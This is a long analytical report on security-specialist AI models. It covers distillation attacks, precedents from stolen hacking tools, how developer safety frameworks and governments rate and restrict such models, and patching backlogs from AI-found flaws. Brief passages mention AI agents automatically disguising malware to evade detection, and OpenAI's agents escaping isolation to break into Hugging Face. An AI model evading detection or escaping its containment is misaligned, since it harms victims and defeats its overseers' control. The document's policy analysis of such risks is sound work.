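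The defences clearly reduced the other models' improvement in coding and cyber attack, but the results in biology were mixed. Because the other models improved, some attacking skill must have passed to them through the conversations alone. Anthropic considers the defences "not yet highly robust" against anyone who deliberately tries to get around them. In August the shortening of remarks applied only to Fable 5, which blocks most offensive requests anyway, and not to Mythos 5.

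Copying one skill may also take far less data than copying a whole assistant. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more conversations and they produce a real improvement. A testing team of 75 users, the maximum in Anthropic's Red Team tier, would reach 10,000 with about 133 conversations each, or six per working day for a month. That looks like an ordinary workload, so a developer cannot rely on volume to catch an approved customer who is collecting training data.

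Security work also produces unusually clean training data, because an exploit either works or fails and a laboratory can discard the failures automatically. A biology laboratory would have to run experiments to find out which advice was correct.

But a model trained on another model's successful attacks may not recover when its own attack goes wrong, which happens often on the long tasks where GPT-6 Cyber has its clearest advantage over Astra. A weak student model may also be unable to imitate those attacks at all. Distillation would therefore be most useful to a laboratory that already has a strong general model and needs examples of the work that public models refuse to do. Such a laboratory might produce many of those examples itself on practice networks.

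A former employee might reveal even more. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research know-how, some of which can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen. For a specialist model, this know-how could include which exercises OpenAI used and how it scored them. Someone who knew this could apply it to their own model without copying OpenAI's weights or querying its models.

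### Security models that anyone can download

Some security models don't have to be stolen because their developers let anyone download them. Cisco released one, Foundation-Sec-8B, in April 2025. It made the model by training Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on a large collection of security texts. The model's eight billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a good gaming computer can run it. A hospital can use it to sort alerts or summarise reports about new threats without sending confidential records to another company.

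Criminals have the same freedom, but they gain little from this model. Foundation-Sec-8B is small and old by the standards of 2026, and Cisco trained it mainly for security knowledge. Nothing suggests that it could build the browser exploits or carry out the long attacks that make the newest specialists dangerous. A security label is therefore a poor guide to risk. An open-weight general model with no security training may be much more useful to an attacker if it is large and recent enough.

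The more serious possibility is that somebody gives a strong open-weight model the kind of training that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber. The August commentary already considers one such model, GLM 5.3, equal to Mythos 5. This is probably too generous, because AISI's July tests of GLM 5.3's predecessor found leading open-weight models several months behind. But anyone with enough hardware and expertise can do the training privately, and if they publish the result, nobody can withdraw it. Cisco, for example, can replace Foundation-Sec with a safer version, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

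## What happened when earlier defensive tools were stolen

No theft of a specialist security model's weights has yet become public, but security companies and governments have lost control of other dangerous tools. The harm depended largely on whether defenders could block the tool and did so in time. A stolen model would be harder to block than most of these tools, though it would cost the thief more to use.

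### FireEye's testing tools

On December 8, 2020, the American security company FireEye announced that hackers had stolen tools from its red team, the employees who test customers' security by imitating real attackers. The team had built the collection over more than 15 years. According to FireEye (2020), the stolen tools ranged from small scripts that gather information about a target to systems for running an entire break-in. Some were public tools that the team had altered to get past basic detection. None contained a zero-day exploit, and FireEye had already released many of the tools to the public.

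FireEye blamed a state but did not name it. Fortune (2020) cited a person familiar with the incident who said investigators suspected hackers close to the Russian government.

FireEye didn't know whether the thieves meant to use its tools or publish them, so it told everyone how to detect the tools. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes the company's count of more than 300 countermeasures. Many were detection rules for widely available security programs, such as Yara, which searches files for telltale patterns, and Snort, which does the same for network traffic. FireEye also listed the known flaws that defenders should repair to make the tools less effective. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, counted 16. A hospital that wasn't a FireEye customer could therefore load the rules and check its machines for those flaws.

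FireEye had seen no sign that anyone had used the tools, and *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported none either. Both statements date from the time of the announcement, so they are little evidence of what happened later. FireEye's expectation that the theft would not greatly help the attacker is more persuasive. A group able to break into a leading security company presumably had good tools already, and less skilled criminals would have gained more if the thieves had published the collection.

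FireEye's shares fell by almost 10% in late trading on the day it disclosed the theft, which gives other companies a reason to delay such an announcement. If FireEye had delayed, defenders would have waited longer for the rules for detecting the stolen tools.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used it for espionage, so its theft is a precedent for the theft of a dangerous tool but not for the misuse of a defensive one. International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the agency used EternalBlue for five years and warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

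Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. Criminals soon began using them. Check Point's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the best-known attack began.

That attack, WannaCry, started on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread rapidly between computers. It infected more than 230,000 computers, according to Virus Bulletin (2018), including some in hospitals.

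The patch had protected newer versions of Windows on computers that installed it, but Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* acknowledges that many customers find updating very difficult in practice. A hospital, for example, may depend on an old machine and be afraid to change its software. Microsoft compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. If anything, the comparison is too mild, because an exploit, unlike a missile, can be reused and copied for others.

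Luckily for defenders, WannaCry's code also contained a kill switch, a built-in way to disable it, and Microsoft released further patches for older systems, Silicon UK reported. EternalBlue remained in circulation despite both measures.

In June the Russian military launched NotPetya as part of Russia's campaign against Ukraine, but the attack quickly spread worldwide. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. NotPetya used the leaked NSA exploits too, according to International Business Times' *Shadow Brokers EternalPulsar malware*. Three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. The leak did not cause all of this damage, because NotPetya could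 also spread with passwords it collected from infected machines. But a tool that the NSA had kept for spying still helped a rival state carry out the attack, three months after the patch.

### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that red teams use to imitate what an intruder does after getting into a network. A small component called Beacon runs on the compromised machine and connects to a control server, through which the operator can explore the machine, install more software and copy data.

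Fortra, the company that sells Cobalt Strike, checks its customers much as AI developers now check theirs, restricts how the product is used, and follows export controls. Criminals avoided these safeguards by stealing older versions and cracking them, which means removing the protection against unlicensed use. Britain's National Crime Agency says criminals had favoured these copies since the mid-2010s. The legal product came with training guides and videos, so even people with little skill could learn to use the pirated one.

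Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware families associated with cracked copies of the security tool Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Some of these attacks delayed chemotherapy and test results. Hackers acting for the governments of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies. Microsoft counted roughly 1.5 million devices that attackers tried to infect this way in two years.

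On March 31, 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about threats, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. The order let them ask internet providers to take the servers offline, which cuts the criminals' connection to infected computers. After an investigation of more than two and a half years, police forces followed with a week-long operation in June 2024, led by the National Crime Agency. It targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

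By March 2025, Fortra reported 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier. Takedowns averaged less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. These are the seller's own figures, but other evidence suggests that the pressure had an effect. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) found that half of the Cobalt Strike control servers it studied disappeared within 5 days, compared with 18.5 days for a less common tool called Viper.

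An attacker who switches to a less familiar tool may therefore get more time. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* describes marked growth in three such tools, RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell. After years of lawsuits and raids, Cobalt Strike, the best-known stolen testing tool, still made up about half of the offensive security tools that the company detected in 2025. A year earlier, it had accounted for two-thirds of the control servers for offensive security tools. Part of that decline may only reflect better detection of the alternatives.

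### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. The Postal Service closed a mail centre in Washington for two years and one in New Jersey for more than three. The antibiotics and closures helped contain the attack. The letters could not start an epidemic because anthrax does not normally pass between people.

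The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending the anthrax letters. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court ever tested the case. The Justice Department traced the spores to a flask of material for testing anthrax vaccines, which Ivins had prepared and controlled. Investigators had compared the spores in the letters with 1,070 samples from laboratories in several countries. Only eight had all four genetic mutations they were looking for, and all eight came from that flask.

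At the FBI's request, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the science. In 2011 it found that the results were consistent with an origin in the flask but did not prove it, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The laboratories had also received imprecise instructions for preparing their samples, which weakened the comparison. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), from the US government's audit office, added that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results.

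Neither review took a position on whether Ivins was guilty. The Justice Department also relied on evidence that the reviewers did not examine, such as unexplained late nights in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. The attribution is therefore the government's conclusion, and the scientific evidence for it is weaker than the government claimed.

If the FBI was right, the dangerous material was the attacker's own work, and the case resembles misuse by an approved user more than a break-in. That would be a reason for biodefence programs to keep checking people after admitting them. The case also shows the weakness of letting people keep the records meant to control them. Investigators found 14 withdrawals from the flask that were missing from its log, including some for Ivins's own use and some for other researchers. An AI developer can record requests automatically on its own servers,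 so an approved user cannot simply leave one out.

### Repairs and recognition

EternalBlue depended on one set of flaws, and a computer with Microsoft's patch was safe from it. Someone who stole GPT-6 Cyber could have it search the patched version of Windows for other flaws, and search again after every update. If a thief had been the first to find the Firefox flaws that the model found for OpenAI, Mozilla would have had to discover and fix each one, possibly only after an attack.

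A particular model may still run low on flaws to find, because each repair removes one, and GPT-6 Cyber failed against fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. But WannaCry did most of its damage on computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old patch. A thief would not need new flaws to attack such computers, since a model can also write exploits for known ones.

FireEye's other defence, detection rules, would also work less well against a stolen model. The rules describe files and network traffic on a victim's computers, but the model would stay on the thief's machines. Victims would encounter only the programs it wrote, which could differ each time. FireEye's red team had altered public tools by hand to avoid basic detection. In the operation that Anthropic linked to a Russian state group, AI agents already did this automatically.

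An intruder's behaviour is harder to disguise. Someone who wants a company's customer records has to reach the database, whether a person or a model wrote the malware. Monitoring for unusual logins or large transfers would remain useful. Such monitoring helped on AISI's research platform, where an advanced alarm system detected some of the models' aggressive behaviour.

A developer could also partly copy FireEye's response. It would still have the original model after a theft, so it could run the model on widely used software and report the flaws to the maintainers. This would let the maintainers fix some of the flaws before the thief found them. The developer would not find everything, because the thief might search other programs or give the model better tools. FireEye's list had 16 flaws, but this list would keep growing, and the maintainers would need time to deal with it.

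### Hardware and the passing of time

A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike runs on ordinary computers, which helped it spread among criminals with little money. A large stolen model needs expensive servers, which should keep the number of people running one much smaller. If they rent those servers, the cloud company could shut the model down once it learned what they were running. Neither limit would apply to a government using its own data centre.

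The hardware is a weaker barrier than its price suggests. One owner can sell access to many criminals, just as unofficial resellers already sell access to Claude, and the exploits a model writes need no special hardware. A group could rent a server for a few weeks, build a collection of exploits and then use or sell them for as long as they worked. Running costs may not deter such a group either. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of AISI's hardened practice network cost about $50, so a thousand such attempts would cost $50,000, far less than the losses from NotPetya. A thief's costs would probably be higher, since a developer's servers are better optimised.

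The anthrax letters are a poor guide to what would happen if a biology model were stolen. According to the government, the flask supplied the dangerous material itself, while a stolen copy of GPT-Rosalind would supply only advice.

A thief also gains less as time passes. AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If a similar gap holds for the newest models, a thief who spent a year slowly leaking one out might end up with nothing better than a model anyone could download for free. The theft would then add little, as with the stolen FireEye tools that were already public.

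An older model can still do harm, however. Outdated versions of Cobalt Strike stayed useful to criminals for years because many of their victims' defences were outdated too. A stolen model would likewise remain just as able to break into a clinic that had not updated its computers, even after better models came out.

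## How safety frameworks and governments treat security-tuned models

A developer's safety framework is a published policy that sets how a model must be protected based on its dangerous abilities. The developer defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer needs safeguards against misuse before releasing it to customers, and security controls against theft. The ratings mostly measure skill. A security-tuned model differs from the general model it is based on mainly in how readily it complies with security requests, so the two often get the same rating.

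### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A High model removes a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks. It might run whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model, with suitable tools and no human help, can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

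For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release and security controls that include restricted access, encryption and independent audits. The 2025 framework has no such list for Critical models and instead commits OpenAI to halt development until the company has worked out what safeguards and security would be enough.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague because a model might greatly strengthen human attackers before it can automate their work. This objection applies especially to specialist models. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber as an aid to expert researchers, and an expert criminal could use it to do serious damage even if the model could never run an attack alone.

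### Fewer refusals, same rating

OpenAI runs its threshold tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and may train a separate variant for them. The tests are meant to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI rates it as if refusals had already failed. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with far more risky requests than GPT-5.6 Sol in the completion test, but in a threshold test both would refuse almost nothing, so their results could differ only because of a difference in skill.

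This is a sensible way to judge the danger of theft, because a thief can retrain the copy. It is less useful for judging the danger of a hijacked account, where refusals matter a great deal. OpenAI addresses that danger in a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a particular release could lead to severe harm and the protection against each. The report goes to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards of High models but may summarise or redact it. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both rated High, and the rating alone does not show that one of them does nearly everything an approved user asks.

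The committee makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without its agreement. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

### When a variant needs its own test

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated release that might reach a threshold if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing the weights, and unexpectedly capable updates, but not training a model to refuse less. OpenAI would still need a new report for such a model if the general model's report relied on refusals, because that report would no longer apply.

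Under a footnote, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its ability has increased significantly. This exception could not apply to GPT-5.6-Cyber, because Sol was already High, but it could matter when the starting point is a weaker general model just short of the threshold. Months of training on exploits are surely a reason to expect improvement, but the footnote leaves that judgement to OpenAI, which cannot know how much the model has improved without testing it.

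OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber before launching it on August 10, 2026, and rated it High but not Critical. According to OpenAI, the model had improved on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not enough to reach the Critical threshold. The mixed benchmark results support this. However, OpenAI launched the model without a system card, its usual public safety report, and promised one "at a later date".

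OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish its findings with each frontier release. The main protection around GPT-5.6-Cyber was the choice of customers, but without the test results those customers had to take OpenAI's word for how dangerous a tool they were bringing into their networks. That problem remains even if, as OpenAI might argue, a model for a few approved customers is not a major release. OpenAI did better with GPT-6 Cyber in November, linking to a system card in its announcement on the day of release.

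### The first Critical models

Three days before it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a general model it was developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Its specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, received the same rating in November.

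| Model | Kind | OpenAI's cyber rating | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | High | About 20 customers approved by the US government |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialist | High | Approved defenders |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | Critical | Organisations in OpenAI's security program, then paying customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialist | Critical | A select group of approved defenders |

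A Critical rating therefore does not keep a model from the public. Anyone with a suitable subscription can use Astra, although Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that OpenAI would limit its strongest security abilities to a small group of trusted testers. For public users, OpenAI relies on refusals, filters and monitoring. It also trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber depend much more on who the customer is.

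GPT-6 Cyber was fairly easy to rate because Astra was already Critical, and security training was unlikely to make it less capable. A specialist based on a general model just below the threshold would be harder to rate. A developer under pressure to release it might be tempted to disregard a small gain in capability.

The Astra rating also tested the promise to halt development. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but did not. On August 7 it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold, but some Astra training and testing continued.

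Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting its framework. In late September, when Astra was already on sale, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for the company's new training practices as work in progress.

The point of writing such a policy early is to decide which precautions are enough before there is a valuable product waiting to be released, but OpenAI decided this afterwards. It can fairly argue that a partial pause was enough while it was unsure of the rating, and that it had strengthened its safeguards by the time of the release.

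The August rules single out specialists in one respect, by requiring OpenAI's strictest research security for work involving Astra or cyber models. That would include GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though it is rated only High. The rules mainly isolate code and networks to prevent another escape like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but isolation also makes theft harder. OpenAI separately announced stronger protection and encryption of weights for "higher-capability models", but did not specify whether that includes a specialist rated High.

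### Vetting as a substitute for refusals

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must show that misuse is unlikely to cause severe harm. For every plausible route to such harm, it must make at least one of three arguments: that the model refuses to give dangerous help, that monitoring would stop users in time, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. The framework's wording therefore allows OpenAI to rely on vetting users instead of on refusals.

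Vetting customers does not protect against every route to misuse. If an intruder takes over an approved customer's account, the customer's honesty no longer matters, and OpenAI has to rely on monitoring and whatever refusals remain. If somebody steals the weights, only security controls could have prevented it. A good Safeguards Report for a specialist model would have to treat honest customers, dishonest customers and hijackers separately.

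The framework also suggests much weaker evidence for vetting than for refusals. To check refusals, OpenAI can pay outsiders to defeat them, run standard tests and count the successes. For trusted access, it suggests widening access gradually and watching for abuse, which reveals a mistake only after someone has been given access. OpenAI could test its vetting more rigorously by hiring people to apply in the name of an invented security firm. The framework suggests a similar test for ordinary accounts, in which testers try to open many without being detected.

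*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it very unclear how much assurance the company would consider sufficient. It expresses little concern about misuse of models that a developer runs on its own servers, because the developer would probably notice small-scale misuse first and could withdraw the model. This is reasonable for misuse through an account, but a developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy.

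Another clause could eventually loosen access to specialists. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival's model is open-weight and anyone can retrain it, since almost any identity check is more protective than a free download. The first condition is harder to meet, because a hosted specialist could still be cheaper and easier to use than the free model.

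### Anthropic and Google

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if it showed that other controls provided equivalent assurance. These could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's because it requires the developer to compare the new controls with the ones it removes. Anthropic's present tiers include most of these controls, but they lack stored logs for customers exempt from data retention, which makes equivalence harder to show.

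The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to run its capability tests without the model's safety training, on the assumption that attackers might steal the weights or get around the refusals. As at OpenAI, a variant would therefore not get a higher rating just for being more permissive. Anthropic had to repeat the full assessment after a large increase in effective computing power or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A security variant trained in a few weeks might not have met either condition. This gap matters little for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they are the same model, so one capability test covers both and only the safeguards need separate assessment.

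That version set no formal threshold for cyber attack capabilities, but Anthropic listed them for investigation and named tiered access as a possible response. The 2026 version recommends that the whole industry protect model weights at SL4 on RAND's scale.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for models that give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. For such models it recommends only about SL2 on the same scale. Verifying users is one of several safeguards Google may choose. The framework requires an internal review of the safeguards before a model becomes generally available, but it is less clear what applies to a limited release, such as the initial release of Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders. A sensible policy would require the review before a limited release too, since those users get the least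 restricted version.

### Government testing

Governments have tested specialist models as well as general ones. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to Britain's AISI and to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, so that both could examine its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI announced this two days after releasing the model to defenders. It did not report any results or explain what it would do if either body found a serious problem.

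An outside laboratory can measure a specialist model's skill in much the same way as a general model's. Safeguards are harder to assess because the most important ones are outside the model. To judge them, CAISI would have to see how OpenAI checks applicants, how quickly it notices a hijacked account and how many people at each customer can use the model. CAISI would learn little about any of this from only sending requests to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

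### The American interventions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government went beyond testing and began to decide who could use certain models. President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework to vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, for up to 30 days before public release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the order made participation voluntary and that officials had not finished developing the framework by late June. A check tied to public release might also miss a specialist model, because its developer may never release it to the public.

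Days after Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government issued a binding directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably verify every user's nationality.

On June 26 the government lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic could again offer it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. Officials may have cleared the less filtered model first because they trusted a short list of known users more than filters that strangers could try to defeat. Fable 5 later returned, and in August Anthropic was relaxing its biology filters.

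OpenAI announced on the same day that it was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. At first, only customers the administration approved could use it, and OpenAI did not name them. This stage seems to have lasted about two weeks, since OpenAI's system card for a broader launch of GPT-5.6 is dated July 9. Sol was a general model that OpenAI had rated High, and the administration requested the restriction well before GPT-5.6-Cyber existed.

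By October the government had a narrower role at Anthropic, helping to review applications for Specialized Access, the company's highest tier. These reviews affect far fewer users than the June directive did, and they don't affect the public models.

### Should governments approve the customers?

A government may know things about an applicant that a developer cannot find out. For example, an intelligence agency might recognise a security firm as a front for a hostile state even though its registration, website and certificates are in order. The developer also earns money from each customer it approves, but if a customer turns out to be an attacker, much of the harm falls on others, such as a hospital or power company. A public body could give more weight to that harm.

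OpenAI accepted the June restrictions but described them as a temporary step towards broader availability and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". This fits its argument that defenders need strong models before attackers get them, since each week of review delays access for most defenders.

OpenAI supports some government involvement. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common transparency rules, stronger public institutions that can test models before release, and government requirements that developers and the companies hosting models secure their systems. Under such rules, a government would judge the model and its safeguards, while the developer would still choose the customers. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this arrangement, but the objection to the June process does not depend on that interest.

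Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, without a law or oversight. A rejected customer had no published criteria to meet. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable 5. Stamos now works for an AI security company, so he is well informed but has a stake in the issue. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of advisers on technology and science, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington with its warnings about Mythos, though he conceded that there was some truth in them.

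These criticisms are strongest against government control of general models, which people use for many purposes besides security. The case for official review is stronger for a permissive specialist model with a few hundred customers, and stronger still for the tier that covers power grids. Even there, the government should publish its criteria and allow appeals. Foreign defenders would also have good reason to worry about a system that once cut them off by nationality.

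Government vetting of customers would not have prevented the April incident, in which outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview with help from someone at an Anthropic contractor. The government would also have to vet the developer's suppliers, and it would still depend on the developer to notice a stolen login.

### Legal duties for a modified model

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far less than Sol, which is a large change in behaviour, but its skill stayed at the same level on OpenAI's scale, so a developer could argue either way about whether the modification is substantial. The report can be part of another document, so the lack of a separate system card at launch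 does not by itself show that OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with California's law and the European Union's AI Act. For the EU, OpenAI will update its confidential report to regulators if it has reason to think its earlier judgement of the risk no longer holds. The framework's examples include further training that materially changes a model's abilities and new uses that materially increase the risk. The second example fits permissive variants better because it does not require the model's abilities to improve. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

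The same document sets a lower bar for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers those that cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya caused up to $10 billion in damage by some estimates. An attack of that size using a stolen specialist model would be well within what the law is meant to prevent, but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's policy.

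Someone other than the original developer may also do the tuning. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general model usually takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Security tuning can change a model's refusals with far less. A firm that turned a strong open-weight model into a permissive hacking assistant might therefore avoid those duties, even if the resulting model were dangerous.

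Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The rules on theft differ more. California requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a theft of weights is a reportable critical incident only if it results in death or injury. A thief who took GPT-6 Cyber and used it quietly for espionage might never cause either. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself. A developer that has signed the code must send regulators a first report within five days of learning about the theft.

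## Whether restricted access gives defenders a lasting lead

A developer that keeps a strong security model from the public hopes to give defenders time to repair software before attackers have something similar. In 2026 Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders four or five months. Some large companies used that time to find and fix flaws in their own products at a record pace. Open-source software did much worse, and by November its maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

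### The argument for a head start

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it expected other developers to match Mythos Preview before long, including some who might be careless about releasing such a model. It therefore gave the model first to companies whose software much of the world depends on. The plan works only if four things are true:

- Defenders get the ability before attackers do.
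- They find flaws that an attacker would otherwise have used.
- They repair those flaws, and users install the repairs, before attackers have a comparable model.
- Neither the model nor the list of unrepaired flaws leaks in the meantime.

Suppose attackers get a comparable model 140 days after defenders do. A defender finds a flaw on day 20, someone checks the report 60 days later, and the maintainer then needs 14 days to write the repair. The repair is ready on day 94, which leaves users 46 days to install it before attackers get their model. If nobody checks the report for 110 days, the repair is ready on day 144, when attackers have already been searching for four days. A better model would shorten only the 20 days spent finding the flaw.

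### Who had the model first

Defenders had Mythos Preview first, apart from the Discord group that gained access on launch day. About 50 organisations began using it in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on June 2, from over 15 countries and neglected fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

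In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. By that estimate, at most one in a thousand of them had access to Mythos Preview. The ratio understates the benefit, because one repair by Microsoft can protect every Windows user who installs it. But Microsoft's repairs don't fix flaws in a booking system that a hospital wrote itself.

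### Ten thousand serious flaws

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000, of which 400 were high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

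The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that forged security certificates. A criminal could have used a forged certificate to run a fake bank website that customers' browsers would accept as genuine. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

The severity ratings tend to be too high, however. Reviewers checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws fell by the same proportion, it would still exceed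 5,000.

Garrity works for the security company VulnCheck, which doubts that attackers would have wanted most of these flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the public CVE list to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of them. The low number could mean that the flaws were unattractive to attackers, or that defenders repaired them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

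### Repairs are now the limit

Nobody outside the partner companies can tell how many of the 10,000 flaws they have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch what they find in their own software. Only the open-source part of the project has a public record. The May figures below come from a message preserved by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, and the November figures come from a dashboard by Anthropic (2026).

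| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

In these 164 days, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates a day. Anthropic and its reviewers reported about 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to work through the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if no new ones arrived. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may miss some patches, maintainers will decide that some flaws are not worth fixing, and Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November.

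In May, Anthropic said that high or critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but this average leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet. Of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, maintainers had patched 75. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, which partly explains the low count. Still, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

A model can search code all night, but people then have to check its findings and fix the flaws. Six outside security firms try to reproduce each candidate flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. The maintainer then has to understand the report, write a fix that does not break anything else and publish a new version.

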